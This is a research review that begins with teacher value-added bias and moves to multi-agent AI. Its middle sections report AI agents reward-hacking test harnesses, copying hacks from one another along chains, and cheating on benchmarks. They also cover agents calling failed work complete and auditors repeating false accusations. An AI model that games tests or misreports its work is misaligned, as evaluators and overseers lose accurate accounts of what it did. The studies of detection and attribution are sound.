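Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tested for bias in a different way, using New York City records. If value-added scores are unbiased, then when a teacher with a high score leaves a school's fourth grade, the next group of fourth-graders should do worse than the last by the amount her score predicts. The researchers calculated teachers' scores from other years' data and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. They found that test results changed by 0.96 points for each point predicted, and concluded that the value-added scores were almost free of bias on average.

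Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same result, 1.03. He then ran another placebo test, replacing pupils' end-of-year scores with their scores from the year before, which the arriving and departing teachers should not have affected. The result should have been zero, but it was 0.144. Apparently, stronger teachers tended to arrive at the same time as stronger groups of pupils, which would make the teachers' scores look more accurate than they were. When he used pupils' gains instead of their final scores, the main result fell from 1.03 to 0.89.

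Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, found a similar figure in New York, 0.171, but attributed it to the test. In their example, a school's mathematics results are unusually good in 1993, perhaps because that year's test happens to suit its curriculum. The fourth-graders of 1993 enter fifth grade with high earlier scores. The fifth-grade teacher also taught at the school in 1993, so her value-added estimate rises too. She leaves the grade after the 1994 school year, and her replacement's estimate doesn't include the school's 1993 results. From 1994 to 1995, the average value-added estimate of the fifth-grade staff and the earlier scores of the pupils entering the grade both fall, even though the two groups of pupils are equally able.

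The researchers confirmed this in a simulation that assigned pupils to teachers at random. The main method correctly gave a figure of about 1, yet the placebo test gave 0.138, close to what Rothstein had found. They then excluded from the New York data the changes caused by teachers who had followed their pupils up from the previous grade. The placebo figure fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which was no longer statistically significant, while the main result changed only from 0.957 to 0.923. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger reached the same view of the placebo test using Los Angeles data in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (2014).

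Rothstein responded by running the placebo test without earlier test scores. He predicted pupils' results only from characteristics such as race, ethnicity and eligibility for free school lunches, and those predictions still rose and fell with the staff's value-added. A lucky test year cannot affect these characteristics, so the 1993 example does not explain this result. But Chetty and colleagues report finding no such link in similar tests in New York, which used parents' income among other things. The problem may therefore exist in North Carolina but not in New York.

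They also disagree about teachers whose value-added could not be calculated because they had taught for only a year or two. These made up 16 percent of teacher records in New York and 27 percent in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues left them out. Rothstein argued that this distorted the comparison and instead included them as average teachers, which lowered the main result to about 0.90. Chetty and colleagues replied that new teachers tend to resemble the ones they replace, so treating them as average makes the result too low. In schools with no missing teachers, the figures were 0.99 in New York and 1.08 in North Carolina. Rothstein considers those estimates too imprecise to settle the disagreement.

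The mechanical explanation is convincing, because random assignment in a simulation can produce almost all of the suspicious figure. The figure alone therefore does not show bias. Rothstein's demographic result is the best evidence that the mechanical effect was not the full explanation in North Carolina.

### Accurate on average, wrong for one teacher

The two sides roughly agree on the average. Rothstein's preferred estimate is about 0.85, and Chetty and colleagues say that every study's estimate is at least 0.86. They argue that the difference between 0.86 and 0.96 hardly matters to a district deciding whether value-added scores are useful at all.

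It matters more to a teacher in Wysocki's position, because a score can be accurate on average and still wrong for individuals. Rothstein gives a formula for the slope that the teacher-switching method estimates:

slope = (V + C) / (V + B + 2C)

V is the variance of teachers' true effects, B is the variance of the lasting bias in their scores, and C is the covariance between the two. C is negative if schools tend to give their best teachers the hardest pupils, because the bias then lowers the best teachers' scores. Rothstein cites an estimate of minus 0.3 for the correlation between true effects and bias. Suppose V is 1 and the standard deviation of the bias is 0.3 times that of true effects. Then B is 0.09, C is minus 0.09, and the slope is exactly 1. The method would detect no bias, even though a typical teacher's score was off by about a third of the typical difference between teachers,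 or about 1.1 points in Washington's mathematics results.

Rothstein estimates that the variance of the bias is 10 to 35 percent of the variance of teachers' true effects, but under other assumptions about the correlation, his results are consistent with anything from 4 to 100 percent. Chetty and colleagues object to those assumptions, but accept that their own method does not measure errors in individual scores and that these errors could be larger than Rothstein suggests. So neither side has established how often a teacher loses her rating because of biased assignment.

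### Telling the causes apart

Luck, biased assignment and a gamed baseline can all produce the same low score in a single year. They differ in what happens in other years and to other teachers' pupils:

| Evidence | Luck | Biased assignment | Gamed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same teacher in later years | The error usually disappears | The error returns while the school forms classes in the same way | The error returns while inflated scores keep arriving |
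| Pupils from different earlier schools | No consistent gap | Any gap depends on how the new school places pupils | Pupils from one school fall short with every teacher |
| Placebo test on last year's gains | False effects from chance | False effects in either direction | The new teachers seem to have raised last year's gains |

The second row is the most useful for detecting gaming. If scores were inflated as much as in Atlanta, the affected children will finish the next year about 0.35 standard deviations below prediction, whoever teaches them. Comparing them with children in the same class who came from honest schools, and who will not have this shortfall, removes the fifth-grade teacher's effect, since she taught both groups.

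One class is too small for this, however. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two years' scores, pupils typically land about 0.71 standard deviations above or below their predictions. In a class with ten pupils from each background, the standard error of the gap between the groups is 0.32, nearly as large as the gap of 0.35. With 60 pupils from each, spread over several classes, the standard error falls to 0.13, and a gap that size would stand out. Wysocki could not have proved her case from her own class, but the district might have found a pattern by following all the children who left the suspect school.

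Timing can also help distinguish gaming from biased assignment. If the next teachers' shortfalls end a year after new monitors arrive at the earlier school, gaming is the better explanation, because the monitors would not have changed biased assignment.

The placebo test is less useful for identifying gaming. If pupils arrive with inflated scores, their new teacher will seem to have raised their gains before she met them and then lowered them. The same will happen if the pupils simply had a lucky year before they reached her. Luck can also produce the jump and fall in scores that Jacob and Levitt looked for in Chicago.

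In some cases, test scores alone cannot show whether the baseline or the teacher is at fault. If every pupil comes from the same earlier school, there is no other group to compare them with. If the new school puts all the children from one earlier school in the same class, an inflated baseline and a bad teacher would produce the same result. Even a clear gap between groups shows only that one school's scores overpredict later performance. The school may have altered answers, coached its pupils for a particular test, or taught them things they forgot over the summer.

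### Running the same agent again

AI agents also vary from one run to the next, because a language model's output is usually partly random and a small early difference can change the course of a long task. Training adds further variation, as in Mao and colleagues' eight training runs with random rewards, which had uneven results. Those runs do not measure how much a finished agent varies when it repeats a task.

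Suppose a reviewer receives a program with 40 failing tests and has a 37.5 percent chance of fixing each one. It will fix 15 on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Two equally good reviewers could easily fix 12 and 18 in a single run each. The spread would be wider if one fault caused several tests to fail, because the reviewer would fix or miss them together.

An evaluator can reduce this noise more easily than a school can, because a school can't repeat a year with the same children. The evaluator can save the coder's program and give the reviewer ten fresh copies, which lowers the standard error of the average from three tests to about one. Biased assignment is also easier to fix. If a dispatcher has been sending the most tangled programs to the best reviewer, the evaluator can assign programs at random instead and run a placebo test to check that the random assignment worked.

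Repeated runs don't correct a false record. If the coder reports 90 passing tests when only 60 pass, the reviewer's ten results will still average about minus 15, with the same small standard error. To find the cause, the evaluator could give several reviewers programs from several coders. If every reviewer does badly with one coder's programs, the problem lies in what that coder hands over, which could be false reports or just programs that are harder to repair.

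## Reward-hacked work passed from one agent to the next

An agent that receives a hacked program inherits its false score and can also learn the hack. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents copy such hacks from one another and what happens when agents pass them on.

### Agents trained to hack

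The researchers, at Meta and Duke University, first needed agents that hacked consistently, which they call source agents. They trained each of four small models on about 47,000 synthetic documents about the software that tests code. The documents described three known ways to exploit this software and condemned all three as misconduct. The models then went through ordinary training on conversations that never mentioned hacking, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems. Most of the reward depended on passing an ordinary evaluator that was vulnerable to the three hacks. All four models learned to hack, although no prompt during reinforcement learning mentioned it. In two of them, the written reasoning concealed almost every hack.

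One hack stops the tests before they can record a failure, another makes a wrong answer count as equal to the right one, and the third alters the reported results. The strict evaluator avoids all three by running the solution on its own, outside the usual testing software, and comparing its answers with the expected ones.

Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three hacks, passed the ordinary evaluator and failed the strict one. Finding a hack in the code is not enough because it may never run, and a gap between the evaluators is not enough because a program can fail the strict one for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. This shows that the rule raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how much hacking the rule misses. The rule excludes, for example, programs that store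 the answers to known tests and programs that contain a hack but also solve the problem.

### What clean agents copied

Two of the trained models served as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered test reports, and Gemma-3-12B mostly stopped the tests early. The targets were 14 models that the researchers had not trained to hack. Each target saw three, five or ten of a source's programs that had passed the automated grader, introduced as the team's earlier solutions to other problems. It then wrote solutions to 163 new problems. The table shows the percentage of each target's submissions that were confirmed hacks.

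| Target | Qwen source, three references | Qwen source, ten references | Gemma source, ten references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The Qwen source probably had more influence because its hack was in a separate file that looked like ordinary test setup. Gemma's hack usually appeared alone in place of the solution. The prompt also told every target that any extra files would load before the tests ran, which may have made the Qwen hack easier to understand. But the prompt alone did not cause the hacking. When the references came from models that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, no target hacked in more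 than 2.1 percent of its submissions.

A low rate can mean that a model refused to copy the hack or did not understand it. Most of the smaller targets stayed near zero, perhaps because they did not understand it. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger programmer, so its 0.4 percent looks more like refusal. However, it was less resistant in another experiment, where a target whose first program failed saw the error report and could revise its work for up to eight rounds. Given three of the Qwen source's programs, GPT-5.5 produced at least one confirmed hack on 14.5 percent of the problems it had initially failed, and given ten, on 24.9 percent. These rates cover only initially failed problems and allow several attempts, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, a test of first attempts alone would have missed this behaviour.

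Hacks also spread through plain language. The researchers had the sources act as planners, describing solutions for another agent to code. About 72 percent of the Qwen source's plans proposed a hack, nearly always openly. Llama-3.3-70B, which had copied nothing from the Qwen source's ten programs, produced a confirmed hack on 16.0 percent of problems when it followed these plans, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on only 6.4 percent. With a clean planner and one attempt, no coder hacked. A model's resistance to hacks in one kind of hand-off therefore does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

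### Hacks that outlast their source

Hu and colleagues arranged clean agents in chains of six, all running the same model, to see whether hacking would continue without the source. The first agent saw the source's passing programs. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs, whether or not they contained hacks.

Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks as the chain went on. The researchers then restricted each chain to problems that its model solved in at most half of its attempts when working alone. On these harder problems, hacking stayed common in the Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro chains that began with the Qwen source. In Gemini-3.1-Pro chains that began with the Gemma source, hacking became more common after the source was gone.

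Some algebra explains why difficulty matters. Suppose that a small share x of the passing programs at one point in the chain are hacks, and that the next agent sees k of them. Its chance of seeing exactly one hack is about kx. Let θ (theta) be the probability that it then produces a hack itself, and let u be the probability that it passes the ordinary evaluator after seeing only honest work. If agents never hack without an example, the share of hacks among the programs it passes on is about:

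next share = R × x, where R = kθ / u

Hacking grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With five references and a 10 percent chance of copying a single hack, R is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80 percent of problems honestly, so hacking fades. If the same agent faces harder problems and passes only 25 percent, R is 2 and hacking doubles at each hand-off, at least at first. This happens because the agent produces less honest work to dilute the hacks, even though it is no more willing to cheat. The formula applies only while hacks are rare. A source that hands over mostly hacks can start a lasting chain even when R is below 1.

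Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard problems with five references when the hacked program included comments justifying the hack. Without such comments, R was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chains. The researchers also used the sixth agent in a Gemini chain as a new source. With ten references from that agent, Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1 percent of its submissions, compared with 15.6 percent when the references came from the original Gemma source.

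The researchers also tested the claim about dilution directly by adding honest, passing solutions to the candidate programs at each hand-off. They calculated that hacking should stop growing once the added solutions made up about 53 percent of the candidates. Hacking grew when they added none, persisted at 36 percent and faded at 53 percent. At 69 percent, the agents had stopped sharing confirmed hacks by the third hop. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one model and one type of hack.

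### Manipulated opinions that fade

In a different kind of chain, later agents weakened the influence of slanted input. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to remove elected officials by recall votes. Three agents in turn judged whether an official should lose office, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), and each passed its verdict and reasons to the next. All three read the same encyclopedia articles and official Facebook posts. The first also read ten real social media comments, which the researchers had selected to lean heavily towards recall.

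The first agent's verdict shifted an average of 0.171 points towards recall compared with identical chains that had no comments. This is about half a step, since agents answered in steps of a third of a point. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, 54 percent less than at the first. More of the shift remained when every agent could read the comments.

Hsu and colleagues found that agents tended to move back towards the verdict they would have reached from the official evidence alone. When a verdict they received differed from their own reading, they changed it 42 percent of the time, and on average moved about a quarter of the way back to their own reading. Three agents are too few to show whether the influence would eventually disappear. A recall vote also has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how far opinions moved, not whether they became worse.

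The transcripts rarely showed the cause. Only 4.9 percent of the reasons that agents gave repeated a specific claim from the comments, yet verdicts that repeated none of those claims moved by 0.147. The reasons became more negative in tone, but a reader would struggle to trace that change to ten comments that later agents never saw.

The two experiments' numbers can't be compared directly because one measures an average shift in opinion and the other measures the share of hacks among passing programs. But differences in their designs may explain why the influence faded in one and could grow in the other. Every agent in the Taiwan chains had the official evidence to counter that influence. In the coding chains, only programs that passed the ordinary evaluator moved on, which removed honest failures, kept successful hacks, and left few honest examples on hard problems. Neither team tested this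 explanation by swapping these features, so it is an inference, although it fits the dilution experiment.

Each experiment shows that the explanation accompanying a piece of work matters. In Taiwan, the later agents' verdicts drifted from their own readings of the evidence by an average of 0.097, but by only 0.021 when the previous agent passed on its verdict and confidence without its reasons. In the coding chains, R rose above 1 only when the work came with a justifying comment.

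### Who gets the blame and who gets the work

In one of Hu and colleagues' chains, the last agent delivers the hack but never interacted with its original source. Failure attribution based on the final program would identify the last agent as the cause, because its code contains the hack. Removing the original source by then would not stop the hack, since the remaining agents already pass it among themselves.

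Even with only two agents, both share the blame. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hacked after seeing work from the partly trained control models, so it needed the source's example. But GPT-5.5 rarely copied the same source's programs on its first attempt, so the example alone was not enough. Scoring with the ordinary tests would credit Claude Opus 4.7 with solutions it had not written. The strict evaluator would remove that credit, but it would not show the source's part unless someone also ran it on the source's programs at the hand-off.

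Honest agents can lose assignments as well as credit. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrators, agents that assign tasks to others, to choose among four coders, a source that reward-hacked and three that did not. The orchestrators could read each coder's earlier programs and see how often they had passed the ordinary evaluator. In a comparison run, the researchers replaced the source with a clean version of the same model under the same label. Several orchestrators chose the hacking version more often than the clean one, although their instructions asked for correct solutions. This also happened when the researchers removed all information about the coders' size and cost.

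Each task went to a single coder, so every extra task for the source was one that a clean coder did not get. A false pass record can easily bring the source extra tasks, since a coder that solves 10 problems in 100 and fakes another 60 looks much better than one that honestly solves 40. More assignments also give other agents more of the source's programs to copy.

A team can avoid relying on one coder by having several attempt the same problem. Hu and colleagues tested this with aggregators, agents that write the team's final answer. Each aggregator received one program from a source and three from clean coders, along with their results on the ordinary tests. On problems where the source's program and at least one clean program passed, no more than 0.9 percent of any aggregator's final answers were confirmed hacks. When only the source's program passed, confirmed hacks made up 42.7 percent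 of Claude Opus 4.7's final answers with the Gemma source and 23.1 percent with the Qwen source. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures were 12.8 and 34.5 percent. No other aggregator exceeded 12 percent, and four delivered no hacks.

Aggregation therefore worked well when the team already had a passing alternative. It was least reliable when every honest coder had failed. A hack misleads an evaluator most in that case, because it makes the whole team's failure look like a success.

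Code review reduced hacking but also blocked good work. When coders had to check their own programs before submitting them, every model hacked less, but most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewers stopped most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when told that the program had passed all its tests, a message that came from the evaluator the hack had fooled. When reviewers could send work back with comments, all of them reduced the number of hacks delivered, several to zero or nearly zero. These strict reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

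Both kinds of mistake matter because, in the equation for chains, review multiplies R by the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for other passing programs. If R is 3.40, hacking fades only if the reviewer accepts hacks less than 29 percent as often as other passing programs. A reviewer that accepts 20 percent of hacks and 90 percent of the rest lowers R to 0.76. If it still accepted 20 percent of hacks but only 50 percent of the rest, R would be 1.36 and hacking would grow.

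### Unearned passes in ordinary benchmarks

Hu and colleagues trained their sources to hack, so their experiments don't show how often a pipeline would contain such an agent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models that weren't trained to hack. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing attempts by single agents on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not really do the intended task, and count it as a violation only if the record shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected or was meant to affect its grade.

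Language models judged each attempt, and a second model challenged every verdict. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. This suggests that the automated verdicts are reliable in clear cases, but it is little evidence of their reliability in cases where people disagree.

Violations were most common on SWEBench Pro, which tests models on fixing and adding to real software projects. The table covers tasks that the compared models from the same company had passed.

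| Model | Tasks | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13 percent, and many were zero. The sharp falls in the newest models' rates may not reflect better behaviour, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to the projects' past versions. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks, but Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the change in tasks explains only a small part of the fall.

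These rates do not translate directly into inflated baselines, because the most common violation was copying the project's own official fix from its stored history. The copied code probably works, so a reviewer who received it would start from a sound program and could still earn fair credit. The coder, however, would get false credit for a repair it had not worked out. The hacks that Hu and colleagues confirmed are worse for the next agent, because they fail the strict evaluator.

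An unearned pass can also mislead the next stage when no agent has cheated. GPT-5.1 Codex had few violations, but another 28 percent of its passes were unearned, without enough evidence to call them deliberate hacking. Some passes of this kind occur because a weak test accepts wrong or incomplete work.

### Building on faulty code

Faulty work can make the next step harder even when that work is scored accurately. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long programming tasks, divided into 574 steps. In each step, an agent had to extend, update or speed up the code it had left at the end of the previous step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 percent of its steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5 percent of its runs.

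Across all models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure. Inherited faults probably explain some of this gap, especially since most steps also retested earlier features. But strong models and easy tasks also tend to produce several passes in a row. Zeng and colleagues did not give agents a correct version of the earlier code for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of inherited faults from the difficulty of the next step.

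The gap puts a rough limit on how far a false pass could distort an evaluation that used these rates as its baseline. If the evaluator mistook a failed step for a passed one, it would expect the next agent to succeed about 70 percent of the time, when 14 percent would be typical. The agent would appear to fall short by up to 56 percentage points because of an error in another agent's record. This figure is calculated from the published rates, and the benchmark did not measure it. Its designers worked hard to prevent hacking, and each agent inherited only its own code.

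An agent's own report would also make a poor baseline. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Steps with such reports failed 57 percent of the time, not much below the 65 percent failure rate for all steps. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout program that passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. Two public tests covered that type of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. An evaluator who relied on the public tests would have given the next stage an inflated baseline.

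## Assigning blame by reading the log

A team of AI agents usually leaves a log of the messages the agents exchanged, the actions they took and the results their tools returned. Failure attribution means using that log to work out which agent made a task fail, and at which step. An accurate method would blame the agent that handed over bad work instead of the later agent that delivered the bad result. This is slow for engineers because logs can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have been testing language models as judges.

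### Which mistake counts

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established the task with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and step in each run. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a team that people designed and average about 52 steps.

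A log may contain many mistakes, some harmless and some corrected later. The annotators looked for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition needs a limit on what counts as a correction. If a correction could replace the planner's first message with the finished answer, the first step would be decisive in every failed run.

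Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of showing a log to a judge. In the all-at-once format, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step. In the step-by-step format, it reads from the beginning and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half. Judges named the right agent most often with the all-at-once format (53.5 percent) and the right step most often with the step-by-step format (14.2 percent). The researchers suggest that a judge needs to see every agent's conduct to pick one out, but struggles to find one detail in a long text. Naming the agent is also easier because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from.

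*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in its benchmark, TraceElephant, and blames the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through, the verifier gets the blame, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

The two rules can assign fault for the same false baseline to different agents. Suppose the coder records 90 passing tests when only 60 pass, the reviewer trusts the figure, and the finished program fails. Under the Who&When rule, the coder is at fault if an honest report would have led the reviewer to repair the program, while under the TraceElephant rule, the reviewer is at fault if checking such figures was its job. This situation may be common. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that in 58.7 percent of the Who&When logs, a verifier or orchestrator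 that was not the labelled culprit did not flag the decisive error, though some of them may have had no real chance to catch it.

### Higher scores and easier logs

Several teams have since improved on the first results. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failed runs. To label a run, they had another model propose a small correction to one step at a time, and re-ran the later steps each time until the task succeeded. They also planted errors in successful runs, so they knew where each error was.

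*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model examine the hand-offs between agents. The model first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used them faithfully and whether it introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In one Who&When log, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which was right.

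The table shows the percentage of failures that each method attributed correctly without seeing the task's correct answer.

| Method | Logs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Who&When, designed team | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| AgenTracer | Who&When, assembled teams | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| BLADE | Who&When, designed team | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| BLADE | Who&When, assembled teams | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| BLADE | Magentic-One with planted faults | 84.0 | 80.9 |
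| Chen and colleagues, log only | TraceElephant | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, log and re-runs | TraceElephant | 60.6 | 27.6 |

When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct answer, their scores from the log alone rose to 65.9 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 30.3 percent for identifying the step. With re-runs, the scores rose to 66.7 and 33.3 percent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that other judges sometimes did worse with the answer than without it.

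Much of the progress on Who&When seems to come from better models. The model behind BLADE named the right step in 24.1 percent of the designed team's 58 runs and 50.0 percent of the other 126 just by reading the whole log. Examining the hand-offs added four correct answers in the first group and five in the second.

The high scores on planted faults are weak evidence of how well log reading works on ordinary failures. Magentic-One is also the system behind the designed team in Who&When, where simple reading found the right step 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent with planted faults. The planted faults may stand out from the text around them, and the logs are shorter. Guo and colleagues also found that a progress ledger gave away the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed it before testing. Had they left it in, a judge could have scored well by spotting the mismatch.

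The findings about individual hand-offs follow the same pattern. When the audit found that an agent had introduced an error at a step, that step was decisive in 59.5 percent of cases in the planted-fault runs. In Who&When, it was decisive in only 11.9 percent, about twice the rate for steps with no such finding.

Judges can find early errors especially hard to locate. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues measured step accuracy of 8 percent for errors in the first third of the log, 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last. The other two systems showed no such trend. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an agent retrieved a sales file with the wrong date at step 2, but the evidence of this appeared only at step 11. A small model blamed a coding error at step 6, the first visible mistake.

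A judge also needs to know what each agent was told. When Chen and colleagues kept only the agents' outputs and removed their inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent for identifying the agent at fault and from 30 to 17 percent for identifying the step. Removing the inputs is particularly unfair to a downstream agent, because the false information it received is often the best evidence that it was not at fault.

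No method can be expected to score close to 100 percent, because people disagree about the labels. Before discussing the difficult cases, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance.

The newest method, from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), traces hand-offs backwards from the final result and gives the judge detailed records of only the relevant steps. In four main tests, it named the exact step at fault only two to three percentage points more often than the best of ten other methods, but it used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens.

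If a judge names the right agent in two-thirds of failures, training that cuts the named agent's reward will penalize the wrong agent in the other third.

### Repair and harm flags

A simpler method compares each stage's answer with the correct one, so it needs no judge. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) used this method on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the planner's choice, and a critic reviewed the result. A stage received a repair flag for correcting a wrong answer and a harm flag for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

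Barrak's rule also assigned an origin to each wrong final answer: the critic if the executor had been right, the executor if it had been wrong and the planner right, and the planner otherwise.

These flags are value-added scores for work that is either right or wrong. A repair scores +1, a harm −1, and anything else 0. A false baseline can therefore reverse them, as it can other value-added scores.

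Suppose the correct answer is B, but the answer key lists D. If the planner chooses D and the executor corrects it to B, the executor gets a harm flag. If the planner chooses B and the executor changes it to D, the executor gets a repair flag for introducing an error. If the planner chooses A and the executor corrects it to B, the log doesn't record the repair, and the planner gets blamed for a failure even though the final answer is correct.

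Barrak's questions had one answer key for all three stages. In a software pipeline, each hand-off may have its own tests, which the preceding stage can game. The next table shows what happens when the coder's work always passes the hand-off tests, whatever its quality, and a check that isn't gamed follows the reviewer.

| Program before and after review | Correct verdict on the reviewer | Recorded verdict |
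|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | No flag, coder is the origin | Harm, reviewer is the origin |
| Wrong, then right | Repair | No flag |
| Right, then wrong | Harm | Harm |
| Right, then right | No flag | No flag |

A false pass at the hand-off can only make the reviewer look worse. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are wrong when the coder hands them to the reviewer, and the coder has faked a pass on 30 of those 40. The reviewer repairs half of the wrong programs, faked or not, and breaks none. It should receive 20 repair flags and no harm flags. Instead it receives 5 repair flags and 15 harm flags, because it gets no credit for the 15 faked programs it repairs and is blamed for the 15 it fails to repair. The rule attributes 15 of the 20 final failures to the reviewer, though the coder caused all of them.

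A false fail has the opposite effect. A reviewer that returns good work untouched gets a repair flag, and if it spoils good work, the rule assigns the blame to the coder. If the same hack gets past the checks at both ends, as can happen when the reviewer copies it from the coder, the rule records no failure and assigns no blame.

### Auditors that repeat an accusation

When different companies run different parts of a pipeline, there may be no shared log. An auditor may have only the reports that each agent filed, which can include opinions about who was at fault. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how such opinions affect the auditor.

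The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Each step had its own agent, which filed a report and could use it to raise an alarm and name the step where it thought the fault began. No agent saw another's report. Arslan planted one defect in each faulty case, either an inconsistent quantity or a missing record, and spread the defects evenly across the first five steps. Each faulty case had a matching version without a defect. GPT-4.1 mini played all the agents in half of the runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other half. The main auditor was a third model, Qwen3-30B.

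In 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, the auditor accused nobody. In defect-free runs where an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party 34.4 percent of the time with GPT agents and 62.6 percent with Claude agents. Arslan concludes that the auditor relays accusations more than it checks them. The difference between runs with and without false alarms supports this, because neither kind contained a defect and only the false alarms gave the auditor someone to accuse. The zero alone would be weak evidence, since a perfect auditor would also accuse nobody when nothing was wrong.

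Arslan then looked at runs with a real defect and deleted the one clause in each report that named the suspected step. The table shows how often the auditor found the true origin.

| Agents | Any agent named the true step | Full reports | Clause deleted | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
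| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor did worse with their full reports than if it had picked one of the five steps at random. The scores after the deletion show that the reports contained useful evidence, but the auditor mostly adopted the agents' conclusion. When records were missing, the GPT agents blamed the first step 95 percent of the time, wherever the defect was.

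Deleting the clause also has a cost, because an accurate suspicion helps the auditor. Arslan expresses the trade-off as:

net change = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

P(wrong) is the share of runs in which no agent named the true step, and P(right) is the share in which at least one did. With the GPT agents, the gain is 41.2 points and the loss is 14.7, so deletion raises overall accuracy if the agents are wrong in more than 26 percent of runs. With the Claude agents, the threshold is 25 percent. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5 percent of the runs in this comparison, and deletion raised the auditor's overall accuracy from 26.0 to 35.5 percent. The Claude agents were wrong in 27 percent, close to the threshold, and accuracy rose only from 63.2 to 63.5 percent.

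Later tests confirmed the benefit of deletion more consistently than the harm. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deletion added between 8.5 and 39.0 points where the agents were wrong and subtracted between 1.5 and 30.0 where they were right. In a simulated software-delivery pipeline, it added 47.7 and 61.1 points with no clear loss. Arslan had originally planned the experiment to test whether agents that share responsibility raise fewer alarms as chains get longer, and found no support for that idea. The deletion was a follow-up, but Arslan fixed the plans for these later tests before collecting the data.

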